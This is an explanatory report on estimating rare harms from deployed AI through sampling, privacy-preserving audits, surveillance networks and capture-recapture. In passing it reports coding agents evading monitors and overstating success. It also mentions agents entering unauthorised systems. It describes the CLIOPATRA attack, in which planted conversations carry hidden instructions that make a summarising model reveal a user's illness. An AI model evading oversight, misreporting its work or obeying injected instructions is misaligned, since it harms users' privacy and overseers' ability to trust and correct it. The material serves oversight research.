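Sharma and colleagues used a design of this kind. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In testing, the screen kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human rater's. By this standard, a moderate case graded as severe still counts as agreement, so the result is weak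 evidence about the number of severe cases, which an incident monitor would most want to know.

### Choosing where to look

A stratified sample divides the records into groups and takes a set number from each. This helps when some groups are much riskier than others. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe problems in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the traffic. With a simple random sample, reviewers would spend much of their time reading conversations about software.

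Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 conversations. Personal conversations are 10% of the traffic and have a harm rate of 8%, while the rest have a rate of 0.5%. A random sample would contain about 100 personal conversations and yield 12 or 13 cases in total. Taking 500 from each group would yield 42 or 43.

The raw rate in the second sample, 4.25%, is far too high because personal conversations make up half the sample but only a tenth of the traffic. Reviewers have to weight each group's rate by its share of the traffic, which gives 10% × 8% + 90% × 0.5% = 1.25%. The stratified sample gives them more than three times as many cases to investigate, but it makes the estimate of the overall rate only slightly more precise.

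Risk-based sampling puts the most suspicious records first. *Hodoscope* (2026), a paper on finding misbehaviour by AI agents without defining it in advance, measures success by the share of actions a reviewer has to inspect before reaching the first confirmed problem. In the example with 100 harms in a million records, a reviewer reading in random order would reach the first harm after about 9,900 records on average. Reading only the flagged records, also in random order, would reduce that average to about 111.

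This method is clearly better for finding a case quickly. But reviewers can't use it to estimate how often the harm occurs unless they also read some of the records that nobody suspects.

### Reading the records that nobody flagged

A company can't know its classifier's sensitivity without reading unflagged records. It can confirm that 90 flagged records are real cases, but it can't tell whether the classifier missed ten others or ten thousand. The missed cases may also differ in kind from the flagged ones. For example, a classifier trained on violent threats could overlook a chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose.

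This check requires reading many records. In the example, 989,911 records are unflagged and ten of them contain a harm. If reviewers read a random 30,000 of them, they will most likely find nothing. By the rule of three, the rate among unflagged records could then be as high as 1 in 10,000, which allows up to 99 missed cases. The reviewers could claim only that the classifier's sensitivity is probably above 48%, since 90 / (90 + 99) = 0.48, even though it is 90%. If they found one missed case, they would estimate that the whole archive holds 33, because they read about one unflagged record in 33.

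Reviewers can improve on this by reading more of the records the classifier nearly flagged, where missed cases are more likely, and weighting the results as in any stratified sample. They should still read some of the records the classifier rated completely safe, since these could include an unfamiliar kind of harm. Planting fake cases takes less work, but it only tests for harms somebody has already thought of.

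### The hospital trigger tool

Hospitals have combined random sampling with two-stage review for years. The most widely used method is the Global Trigger Tool, developed by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit. Reviewers search a random sample of patients' charts for "triggers", which are clues that something may have gone wrong. *Evaluation of Global trigger tool as a medication safety tool* puts the number of triggers at 47 to 55. A trigger such as a blood transfusion or an abnormal laboratory result is a reason to read the chart more closely, though it does not prove that anyone made a mistake.

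*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) applied the method at a 650-bed hospital in Linköping, Sweden. Every month from 2009 to 2012, nurses searched 20 randomly chosen charts, spending at most 20 minutes on each. The nurses and a doctor then decided together whether medical care had harmed the patient. For each harm they found, they checked whether anyone had entered it in the hospital's voluntary reporting system.

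The reviewers found 271 harms in 960 charts, affecting about one patient in five. Staff had reported 17 of these harms, or 6.3%. Allowing for chance, the true share of harms reported was probably between 4% and 10%.

The hospital's reporting system received 24,834 reports over the same four years, including near misses as well as harms. The hospital had 128,100 comparable admissions in that period. If the sample was typical, about 36,000 harms occurred in those admissions, and staff reported perhaps 2,300 of them. A manager who saw thousands of reports arrive every year could easily have believed that the system was catching most problems.

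Other hospitals have had similar results. Rutberg and colleagues cite a study at the Mayo Clinic in which reviewers using the trigger tool found harm in 27.7% of patients, compared with 5% using staff reports. According to *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, a 2016 review concluded that voluntary reports capture about 4% of the events detected by trigger-based review.

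Reviewers using the tool agree much better than chance but far from perfectly, with a mean kappa of 0.65 cited in the Estonian study. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* points out that one method may miss an event that another finds, so chart review does not give a complete count either. Rutberg and colleagues saw no significant change in the rate of harm over four years, but with only 20 charts a month, or 240 a year, they could easily have missed a fall from 20% of patients to 15%.

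The Swedish reviewers also read records from after the hospital stay. For 40 of the 197 harmed patients, the harm came to light only after they had gone home, when they saw a local doctor or returned to hospital. A review of chatbot conversations has no such later records unless someone follows up with the user.

For an AI agent, triggers could include a login to an unfamiliar system, a deleted file or a second attempt at a command that a security control had blocked. But triggers work well in hospitals partly because harm is common there. *Predictive Power of the "Trigger Tool" for the detection of adverse events* gives a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 93.6% in general surgery. With that accuracy, if 20% of patients suffer harm, about 77% of flagged charts are real cases. If only one record in 10,000 contained a harm, 0.13% of flagged records would be real cases.

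The method would therefore suit frequent AI errors, such as mistakes in AI-written medical notes, for which a few hundred records might be enough. If a harm occurred in one session in 10,000, a sample the size of the Swedish one would have less than a 10% chance of including a case.

### What samples of AI conversations have found

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a figure Mengesha and colleagues cite, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

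These are estimates of how many users are in distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. They also depend on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages, a third of the share for users, even though the definition for messages was broader.

OpenAI published no sample size or margin of error for these estimates, and warned that they "may change materially". The base-rate problem shows how much they could change. If a classifier flags some share of users, the true share is:

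true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity flagged 0.15% of users. If its specificity were 99.99%, the true share would be about 0.156%. At 99.9% specificity, it would be about 0.056%, and most of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but outsiders would need its error rates to check.

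More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with the wider project. They rated the quality of ChatGPT's answers, which is a different task from checking how many users were at risk. Their ratings agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

The study by Sharma and colleagues covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025. Its most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", in which Claude confirms a delusion or invents information. This appeared in 0.076% of conversations. With a sample this large, chance alone would move that figure by only about 0.004 percentage points either way. Labelling errors matter much more. If the initial screen missed a tenth of severe cases, for example, correcting for it would raise the figure to about 0.084%.

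Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe problems more often than to the average conversation. A system that relied on complaints would therefore probably miss many of these problems, which is a strong argument for sampling.

Companies often support their labels by reporting how often human raters agree with them overall. In a 2025 appendix, Anthropic reports that human raters agreed with Claude 84.3% to 93.9% of the time, depending on the category. Such figures are much less informative for rare harms, because if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a program that labels every conversation harmless is right 99.9% of the time.

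In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR write fixed questions, which Claude answered by reading samples of conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that each group received aggregate findings from about 250,000 conversations. The researchers could ask questions that Anthropic might not have asked, but with only aggregate findings, it is hard to check whether Claude labelled a particular conversation correctly.

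| Study | Sample | Who applied the labels | Main result | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not published | OpenAI's own detection system | 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | None published for this figure |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude conversations | Two Claude models, tested against human labels | 0.076% with severe potential to distort reality | None published, though two of the four authors work outside Anthropic |
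| Anthropic's pilot | About 250,000 conversations per group | Claude | Three separate studies | Outsiders wrote the questions and analysed the results |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | 8,600 coding sessions | A language model | Severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of public sessions, severe overstatement of success in 1.8% | Anyone can reread the public sessions |

Transluce's study is the smallest but the easiest to check, because much of its data is public. However, people who let others publish their coding sessions may not be typical users. The sessions also came from real use, in which people choose different models for different tasks, so the results can't show which company's agent behaves best.

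An outside check of the larger studies would be fairly simple to design. Independent reviewers would label a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations without seeing the company's labels, then compare their labels with the company's. But at a harm rate of 0.1%, they would need to read several thousand unflagged conversations just to rule out a large number of missed cases, and nearly all of those would be private conversations in which nothing had gone wrong.

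## How can private records be checked without exposing them?

People have good reasons to keep outsiders from reading thousands of private conversations in which nothing has gone wrong. A hospital's logs contain diagnoses. A law firm that shows its clients' documents to an outsider may lose the right to keep them out of court. A manufacturer's prompts may describe a product it hasn't announced, and users who think the government is reading their conversations may stop asking about their health or politics. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) add in *Clio* that competitors could learn about a provider's customers from usage data, and that distressing conversations are hard on the people who review them.

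But if everyone with a good reason to refuse did so, reviewers would mostly see records from people with nothing sensitive to say. Several methods try to extract the useful counts while keeping the records private.

### Sending the question to the data

The FDA has a similar problem with medical records. In February 2016 it fully launched the Sentinel System, a network of insurers and healthcare organisations that answer questions about drug safety without handing over their patients' files. Despite the name, the members are not sentinel sites that look for cases and report every week. The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* and the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) describe the procedure:

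1. Each member converts its billing and medical records into a common format, and removes or masks direct identifiers such as names. The records stay under its control.
2. The member runs a program that checks the data for gaps and contradictions. Staff at a central office then compare the results with the member's previous update.
3. When the FDA has a question, the office sends every member the same analysis program, and each member runs it on its own data.
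4. The members return summary results, which the office combines into a report for the FDA.

In April 2024, 128.7 million people were enrolled with members and adding new data. The Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* gives a later figure of 138.7 million.

One of the system's studies began with a published report about a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta blocker. The FDA used the network to find out how often children took beta blockers and how often their blood sugar then fell too low. To use invented numbers, if one insurer had six cases among 4,000 treated children and another had 11 among 10,000, the office would learn only that there were 17 cases among 14,000. After considering the study's results and other evidence, such as poison-centre data, the FDA added a warning to the labels of all beta blockers.

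Here, a case report first raised the concern, and the network helped measure the problem. The network can also scan for unexpected side effects without a prior suspicion. By the end of 2024, alerts from two of these scans had led the FDA to open formal inquiries, both of which it closed at an early stage. The drugs may have been safe, but scanning has not yet been shown to work as a way to discover new dangers.

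When an alert needs a closer look, FDA staff can go beyond the network's totals and examine individual patients' medical histories. The Sentinel Operations Center counts 11 such analyses between 2022 and 2024.

### What an AI network would have to record

A common format limits the questions that a network can answer. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA recorded 134 safety concerns that its system could not adequately assess. Excluding a group of concerns about pregnancy, 60 needed clinical data that the records lacked, such as laboratory results. Having too few patients was the problem for only three.

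For AI, this suggests that agreeing on what to log matters more than recruiting a huge number of firms. A network looking for unauthorised access by agents would need at least these fields:

| Field | Purpose | Example from the haulage firm |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | To find faults that affect only one version | The version that ran each task, not just the product's name |
| Exposure | To provide a denominator | 2,000 tasks a month |
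| Systems entered and systems permitted | To let a program look for unauthorised access | 41 entered, 40 of them permitted |
| Result under a common case definition | To make firms' counts comparable | One probable case |
| Retention period | To show how much of the past the firm can search | 30 days |

The central office could then ask every firm how many tasks its agents had completed with a given model version, and in how many of those tasks an agent had entered a forbidden system.

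Even a clear trend is hard to interpret without exposure counts. Dai and colleagues describe research on Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship. These posts appeared to increase substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o, but the researchers had no data on overall usage, so they could not tell how common this use was.

The retention period matters because a firm can't find cases in logs it has deleted. Over six months, the haulage firm's agent completes 12,000 tasks, but the firm can search only the last 2,000. If it finds one case, the observed rate is 1 in 2,000. Dividing by all 12,000 tasks would make the agent look six times safer. The EU AI Act will require firms that provide or use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but this rule has been postponed to December 2027 or later.

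Totals can still reveal private information. If the office publishes a count of 17 cases for all firms and a count of 16 for all firms except the haulage firm, anyone can subtract to learn that the haulage firm had one case. A network therefore needs rules about which totals it releases, as well as who sees the records.

### How Clio summarises conversations

The FDA's method works best when someone already knows what to ask. Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to find patterns nobody has thought to look for. Tamkin and colleagues describe how a language model first extracts the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details. For example, if a teacher in a named village asks about the side effects of her chemotherapy, the summary might be "asks about side effects of cancer treatment".

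Clio then converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses these lists to group the conversations. It discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, based on a sample of its summaries. Finally, another model removes any descriptions that contain private information.

In a test on 19,476 AI-written conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, though AI-written conversations may be tidier than real ones. The test doesn't show whether Clio can recognise harm. The researchers also ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is not much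 of an obstacle.

Clio has already revealed misuse that was invisible in single conversations. It showed that many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Anthropic discovered that they belonged to a coordinated spam operation. Clio can also expose weaknesses in a company's other safeguards. Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged only 60% of one group of conversations in which users asked for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content.

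Clio's privacy protections make leaks less likely but don't rule them out. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit the minimum group size to learn a user's illness. Suppose Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations. An attacker who knows a woman's age and one of her symptoms submits 49 conversations that resemble hers. If Clio groups her conversation with them, the group reaches 50 and Clio describes it. The attacker also hides instructions in the 49 conversations to make the model include her illness in the description.

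The researchers tried this on their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones. They extracted the illness from up to 65% of the target conversations, and were almost always right when they claimed to have found it. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations. Against the live service, an attacker might have to submit millions of conversations to get enough of them into the sample.

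Anthropic had the data it shared with outside researchers in a 2026 pilot audited for privacy, and the auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider a malicious researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who plants conversations before a study. One of the three works at Google, a competitor of Anthropic, but their test does not contradict the audit. The attack is probably impractical for most people today, though that could change.

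### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy guarantees that a published statistic reveals very little about any one person. Suppose 120 people received a dangerous dose recommendation from a chatbot last month. The provider adds a small random number to the count and publishes, say, 121.3. If one of those people had never used the chatbot, the true count would have been 119, and the provider could easily have published the same figure.

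More precisely, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε:

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. The provider chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular woman was among the 120 could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result, even if they knew everything about everyone else.

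If each person can change the count by at most one, the provider can meet this condition by drawing the noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the noise is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time, so a count of 120 remains useful.

Each new answer reveals a little more, and the values of ε add up. If a provider publishes a count every week and wants the year's total to stay at 1, each week's ε can be only 1/52. The noise then ranges from about −156 to 156, and a weekly count of 120 is hard to distinguish from zero.

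Someone also has to know the true count before adding the noise, and users may not trust the provider with it. Secure hardware can help, as in a system called "provably private insights" that Google Research described in 2025. A phone encrypts its data, and only a secure processor that proves it is running approved, published code can get the key. Inside the processor, a language model sorts the records into categories, and only noisy totals leave it. Google used the system to study how people use the Recorder app on its phones.

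Users then have to trust the hardware and the published code instead of Google's employees. This is an improvement but not a complete solution, because researchers with physical access to secure processors have extracted secret keys from them. The guarantee also covers only privacy, not the accuracy of the total, which will be wrong if the language model misclassifies a novelist's murder scene as a real threat.

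### Losing the case that matters

These protections make it harder for a regulator to find one serious incident. When the haulage firm's agent logs in to a supplier's system at 3 a.m., Clio would put that session either in a group of ordinary accounting tasks, whose description would probably omit the login, or in a group of its own, which Clio would discard. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

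With differential privacy, the limit follows from the definition. Suppose a regulator receives one noisy count a month from the whole network, protected at ε = 1 for each case, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a month without cases. One case can raise the chance of an alarm by a factor of at most 2.7, to about 14%. No analysis of the published count can do better, because the guarantee applies to everything anyone might do with it. With Laplace noise, the chances improve quickly as cases accumulate:

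| True cases in the month | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% |

The table assumes that the network sums the firms' true counts and then adds noise once. If 10,000 firms each added their own noise before reporting, the combined noise would have a standard deviation of about 141, which would hide ten incidents. Secure hardware therefore helps accuracy as well as privacy, because it can combine the true counts without showing them to anyone.

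Organisations relax these protections when they need to find individual cases. Anthropic says its employees cannot access raw conversations when they use Clio to study general usage. But for safety investigations, the company turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The FDA's access to individual patients' histories serves a similar purpose.

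A regulator could use noisy totals to track common harms, but require firms to report each sentinel event, such as a confirmed break-in by an agent, without noise. It would then request only the records connected with that event. The people involved would lose some privacy, so the law should specify which events justify a request and who must approve it.

### Who should do the checking?

Providers have the easiest access to any conversations they retain. They can start checking immediately, and they know their systems best. But a provider that finds a serious fault may have to pay for it, and outsiders can't tell whether it looked in the right places.

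A licensed auditor would have less reason to ignore problems. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers that took part. Certifying a model is different from checking what happens after customers start using it, so an auditor would also need a right to see logs. CalMatters reports that the November recommendations would let California license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. The governor has also brought forward laws that create a register of auditors and set standards for them.

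Evaluators embedded in a company could watch problems develop. METR's investigators at OpenAI could examine only one week in July, but an evaluator who had worked there since May might have seen the earlier warnings. However, the company controls access to the building and the computer accounts, and evaluators who depend on its goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. They would also see little of what happens inside client firms.

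The EU's AI Office is independent of the companies and has the legal power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself. But these powers were designed mainly for examining models, not for reading customers' conversations. For high-risk systems, national authorities will be able to request automatic logs from a provider, but only those the provider controls, so they might not be able to get the haulage firm's own records this way.

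| Checker | Access | Independence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Retained conversations and automated checks | None | Already doing it |
| Licensed auditor | Whatever the law or a contract allows | Good if the state assigns auditors, weaker if companies choose them | California is setting standards; licensing is a recommendation |
| Embedded evaluator | Potentially broad inside the company, little outside it | Depends on the terms of access | METR's short visit to OpenAI is a precedent |
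| EU regulator | Documents, models and some logs | High | Powers over general-purpose models apply; rules for high-risk systems postponed |

The FDA's approach seems the most promising for routine counts. An auditor could write the detection program and choose the questions, and the provider could run the program and return the totals. The auditor would also need to plant test cases and reread a small random sample of records, because a provider could otherwise run the program on a selected part of its data. A regulator would step in when a count or a sentinel event justified opening individual records.

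### Counting without keeping records

These methods don't work if the records no longer exist. But some providers already run automated checks under zero-retention contracts, and those checks could also count the total number of conversations and the number flagged. This would provide an exposure count and a rough signal with little loss of privacy.

The flags would be hard to interpret because most would probably be false alarms, and nobody could identify the real cases from a total. A better design would keep the flagged records on the client firm's computers for a few weeks, encrypted with a key that the firm holds. The firm could then check them or let an auditor check a sample. A detector could also miss harm that becomes apparent only later, and without a record nobody could go back and look.

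*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposes a similar system for medical AI, building on the FDA's network. Software inside each hospital would check the records connected with an AI device for errors and safety problems, and produce anonymised summaries. Hospitals, the manufacturer and the FDA would share the results. If one hospital had far more errors than the others using the same device, the cause might be its patients or the way its staff used the device.

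Their proposal also includes a check that can work without any patient records. For some devices that change as they process new data, hospitals would periodically rerun the tests that the manufacturer used to get the device approved, without seeing the manufacturer's code or showing it patient data. An auditor could test the biased hiring tool in a similar way, using paired CVs. This method would be less useful for the haulage firm's agent, because a standard test is unlikely to include the old email that contained the supplier's password.

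Coleman and Pencina want participation to be voluntary and argue that manufacturers will join because undetected faults could lead to lawsuits and damage their reputations. This is plausible for hospitals and device makers, which already keep careful records and are regulated. It is less plausible for a firm that suspects its hiring tool is biased, because rejected applicants could use an accurate count as evidence against it.

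Local detectors depend even more on cooperation when the model runs on a private machine. A developer could distribute a detector with its model's weights, but the machine's owner could delete it, alter it or disconnect it from the internet. Secure hardware could prove that a particular computer was running the detector, but it could not rule out a second copy of the model running without the detector on another computer. Someone who downloads a model to break into other companies' systems would have a strong reason to run such a copy.

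## What can be said about deployments that nobody samples?

Someone who downloads a model to attack other companies is unlikely to join a sentinel network. Plenty of ordinary firms will also be missing from a regulator's register, some because they don't realise that software they bought contains an AI agent. These deployments lie outside the sampling frame, which is the list from which the regulator can draw a sample. If the frame covers a share c of all deployments (its coverage), then:

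overall rate = c × rate inside the frame + (1 − c) × rate outside it

A sample provides evidence only about the rate inside the frame. To estimate the overall rate, the regulator also needs an assumption about the deployments outside it, or some other way to observe them.

### How much depends on one assumption

Suppose 10,000 firms run the same agent, but 2,000 of them are not on the register, so c is 0.8. Inspectors check 3,000 of the 8,000 registered firms at random and find no incidents. By the rule of three, at most about 0.1% of registered firms had one. But all 2,000 unregistered firms could have had an incident, so the upper limit for the whole population is:

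0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.08%

That is about 2,008 firms. Even if inspectors checked all 8,000 registered firms and found nothing, the limit would fall only to 20%.

It is hard to believe that every unregistered firm has had an incident. The regulator might assume that their rate is at most ten times the 0.1% limit, or 1%. The overall limit is then 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%. But the result depends heavily on the number ten:

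| Highest rate assumed for unregistered firms | Overall limit | Firms with an incident, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, the same as registered firms | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1%, ten times as high | 0.28% | 28 |
| 10%, a hundred times as high | 2.08% | 208 |
| No assumption | 20.08% | 2,008 |

Epidemiologists faced an extreme version of this problem in April 2020, when Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population for COVID-19. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) showed that without an assumption about untested people, the share infected could have been anywhere in a range more than 99 percentage points wide. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was plausible because people mostly got tested if they had symptoms or had been near a patient. This assumption lowered the upper limit for Illinois to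 about 52%, which was still high partly because they allowed that up to 40% of negative results could be wrong.

Weak assumptions are still enough to settle some arguments. Fairly early in the pandemic, *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) showed that COVID-19 was deadlier than flu by assuming limits on how selective testing was.

The equivalent assumption for AI would be that unregistered firms are no riskier than registered ones, which is much harder to defend. Doctors were testing the people most likely to be ill, whereas a register mostly contains firms organised enough to register. Unregistered firms are probably riskier, and data from registered firms can't show by how much.

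A fairly small number of inspections could replace the assumption. If inspectors checked 300 random unregistered firms and found nothing, the rule of three would give a limit of 1% for that group, the same as the "ten times" assumption. These 300 inspections would reduce the overall limit far more than another 5,000 inside the register. However, it is difficult to draw a random sample of firms that are on no list.

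### Estimating missing incidents from two lists

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then making a second catch. If the second catch includes a fifth of the marked fish, it probably contains about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, with overlapping lists of patients.

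Suppose one list has 60 AI incidents and another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The second list caught 12 of the first list's 60, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all incidents, there were 40 / 0.2 = 200. Chapman's formula, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses to estimate how many cases two reporting systems missed, corrects for a bias in small samples:

N = (60 + 1) × (40 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 191

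Together the lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so an estimated 103 are on neither. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 118 to 265. The estimated total is even less stable when the overlap is small. If the lists shared only two incidents, finding a third would reduce it from about 830 to 620.

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (2015) used overlapping lists to estimate how many people American police had killed. Over eight years, one federal programme had recorded 3,620 killings and another 3,385. Together they covered 5,324 different cases. The estimated total was 7,427, so about 28% of killings appeared in neither programme. The Bureau labels the estimate a lower bound in its yearly figures.

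A related method, from *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), models both the incidents that no reporting system recorded and the deaths in them. Estimating victims as well as incidents would be useful for AI, where one incident may harm one person or thousands.

No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to AI incident databases. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the method's conditions. The lists must be independent, researchers must be able to match their entries, every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and the population must not change during the count. Existing AI incident databases would probably fail the first three conditions.

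### When the lists are not independent

The AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies, are not independent sources. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found 657 incidents in the first and 905 in the second in May 2024, but AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AIID's incidents. Both databases also rely on press coverage, so a widely reported incident is likely to reach both even if neither copies the other.

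Copying between lists makes the estimate too low. In the earlier example, suppose the editors of the second list also copy 20 incidents from the first that they would otherwise have missed. The second list grows to 60 and the overlap to 32, and the formula now gives an estimated total of 112. The lists still contain the same 88 incidents, but the estimated number missing from both has fallen from 103 to 24.

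Adding more lists does not always solve this. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three, so that researchers can check whether any two are dependent. But Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, show that the method can fail badly even with three lists. They used records of people in England who had received drug treatment, been arrested for possession or been on probation. Courts and police often refer drug users for treatment, so many people were on one list because they had been on another.

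The lists contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have picked the one with the highest estimate, which experts considered impossible. Jones and colleagues recommend building the model from knowledge of how people move between the lists, because the overlaps alone can't show which model is right. For AI incidents, this would mean recording where each database editor first heard about an incident.

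Matching is also difficult. Agarwal and Nene found only six data fields common to the AIID and AIAAIC, and the OECD's monitor can split one event into several entries. If researchers missed four of the 12 shared incidents in the example, the estimate would rise from 191 to 277. Such errors raise the estimate and copying lowers it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

### Incidents that are hard or impossible to list

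Some incidents are much easier to notice than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures by AI agents, got its largest block of records from a single research site and cautions that its counts do not measure how often incidents happen.

Capture-recapture can miss most incidents if some are more visible than others. Suppose there are 100 conspicuous incidents, of which one list includes 40% and the other 30%, and 1,000 obscure ones, of which the same lists include 2% and 1%. If the lists are independent within each group, they will contain about 60 and 40 incidents, with about 12 in common. These numbers match the first example, so the formula still gives about 191, but the true total is 1,100.

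The method leaves out any incident that can't appear on either list. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing databases contain only incidents that someone made public or reported voluntarily, which excludes any that nobody noticed or that a developer kept private. The overlap between the lists would be the same whether there were 50 such incidents or 50,000.

A regulator could get a better second list by inspecting firms at random, because the choice of firm would not depend on what it had reported or how much press attention it had received. If inspections found 20 incidents and firms had already reported four of them, firms are probably reporting about a fifth of the incidents that inspectors can find. The Swedish hospital that compared random patient charts with staff reports used much the same method. The result would still apply only to registered firms.

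### How vets declare a region free of a disease

Veterinary authorities must decide whether it is safe to import cattle from a region where nobody has found a disease. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, which concerns classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, explains that no country can be proven with certainty to be free of the disease. EU law now refers to countries as having a "negligible risk" of the disease instead of being free of it.

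The authorities test the narrower claim that infection is below a chosen low level, called the design prevalence. They calculate how likely their testing would have been to find at least one case if the disease had been present at that level. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula as for sampled records, with herds in place of records. But the authorities state the design prevalence in advance, along with the case definition, the population and the period. The choice of prevalence often depends on the consequences. *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* explains that a country keeps its official brucellosis-free status if at least 99.8% of its herds are free. To leave a safety margin, the researchers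 tested whether surveillance could detect infection in 0.1%, 0.05% or 0.02% of herds.

They calculate the chance of detection in a real population with a scenario tree, which shows each step between infection and discovery. The first branches divide herds into risk groups, such as those that import cattle and those that don't. The next branches give the chance that a herd in each group is infected, and later branches give the chance that a test detects the infection. For passive surveillance, *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation* starts from an animal with visible signs of illness and follows the case to reporting and testing, much like the detection chain for AI incidents.

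The tree also shows which herds to test. Suppose 10% of herds import cattle and are five times as likely to be infected as the rest. At a design prevalence of 0.2%, about 0.71% of the importing herds and 0.14% of the others would be infected. With a test that detects 90% of infected herds, reaching 95% confidence would take about 1,660 randomly chosen herds, but only about 465 importing ones. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* describes how researchers in Switzerland chose high-risk farms this way to keep their samples small.

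The saving depends on the fivefold risk estimate being right. If importing herds are no riskier than the others, testing 465 of them gives only about 57% confidence.

The probability that a region is free of disease depends partly on how likely infection seemed before testing, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that the region is free. If there was an even chance that the disease was present at the design prevalence, a negative result raises the probability of freedom to about 95%. If the chance of infection was 90%, the same result raises it only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%.

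### What an equivalent claim about AI would require

A regulator could make a similar claim about AI: "If at least 0.5% of registered firms using this model version had an agent enter another organisation's system between January and June, our inspections would have had a 95% chance of finding a case." If inspections detect 80% of such incidents, supporting this claim would take about 750 random inspections.

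The regulator would need a complete enough register, a fixed case definition and firms' logs for the whole six months. It would also need to know how often inspectors miss an incident. Meletis and colleagues note that veterinary researchers often have to guess how likely testing is to detect an infected herd, and that a missed outbreak may not show that the guess was wrong, because any imperfect test can miss one. Planting fake incidents in firms' logs, as in a sentinel network, would help to measure how often inspectors miss them.

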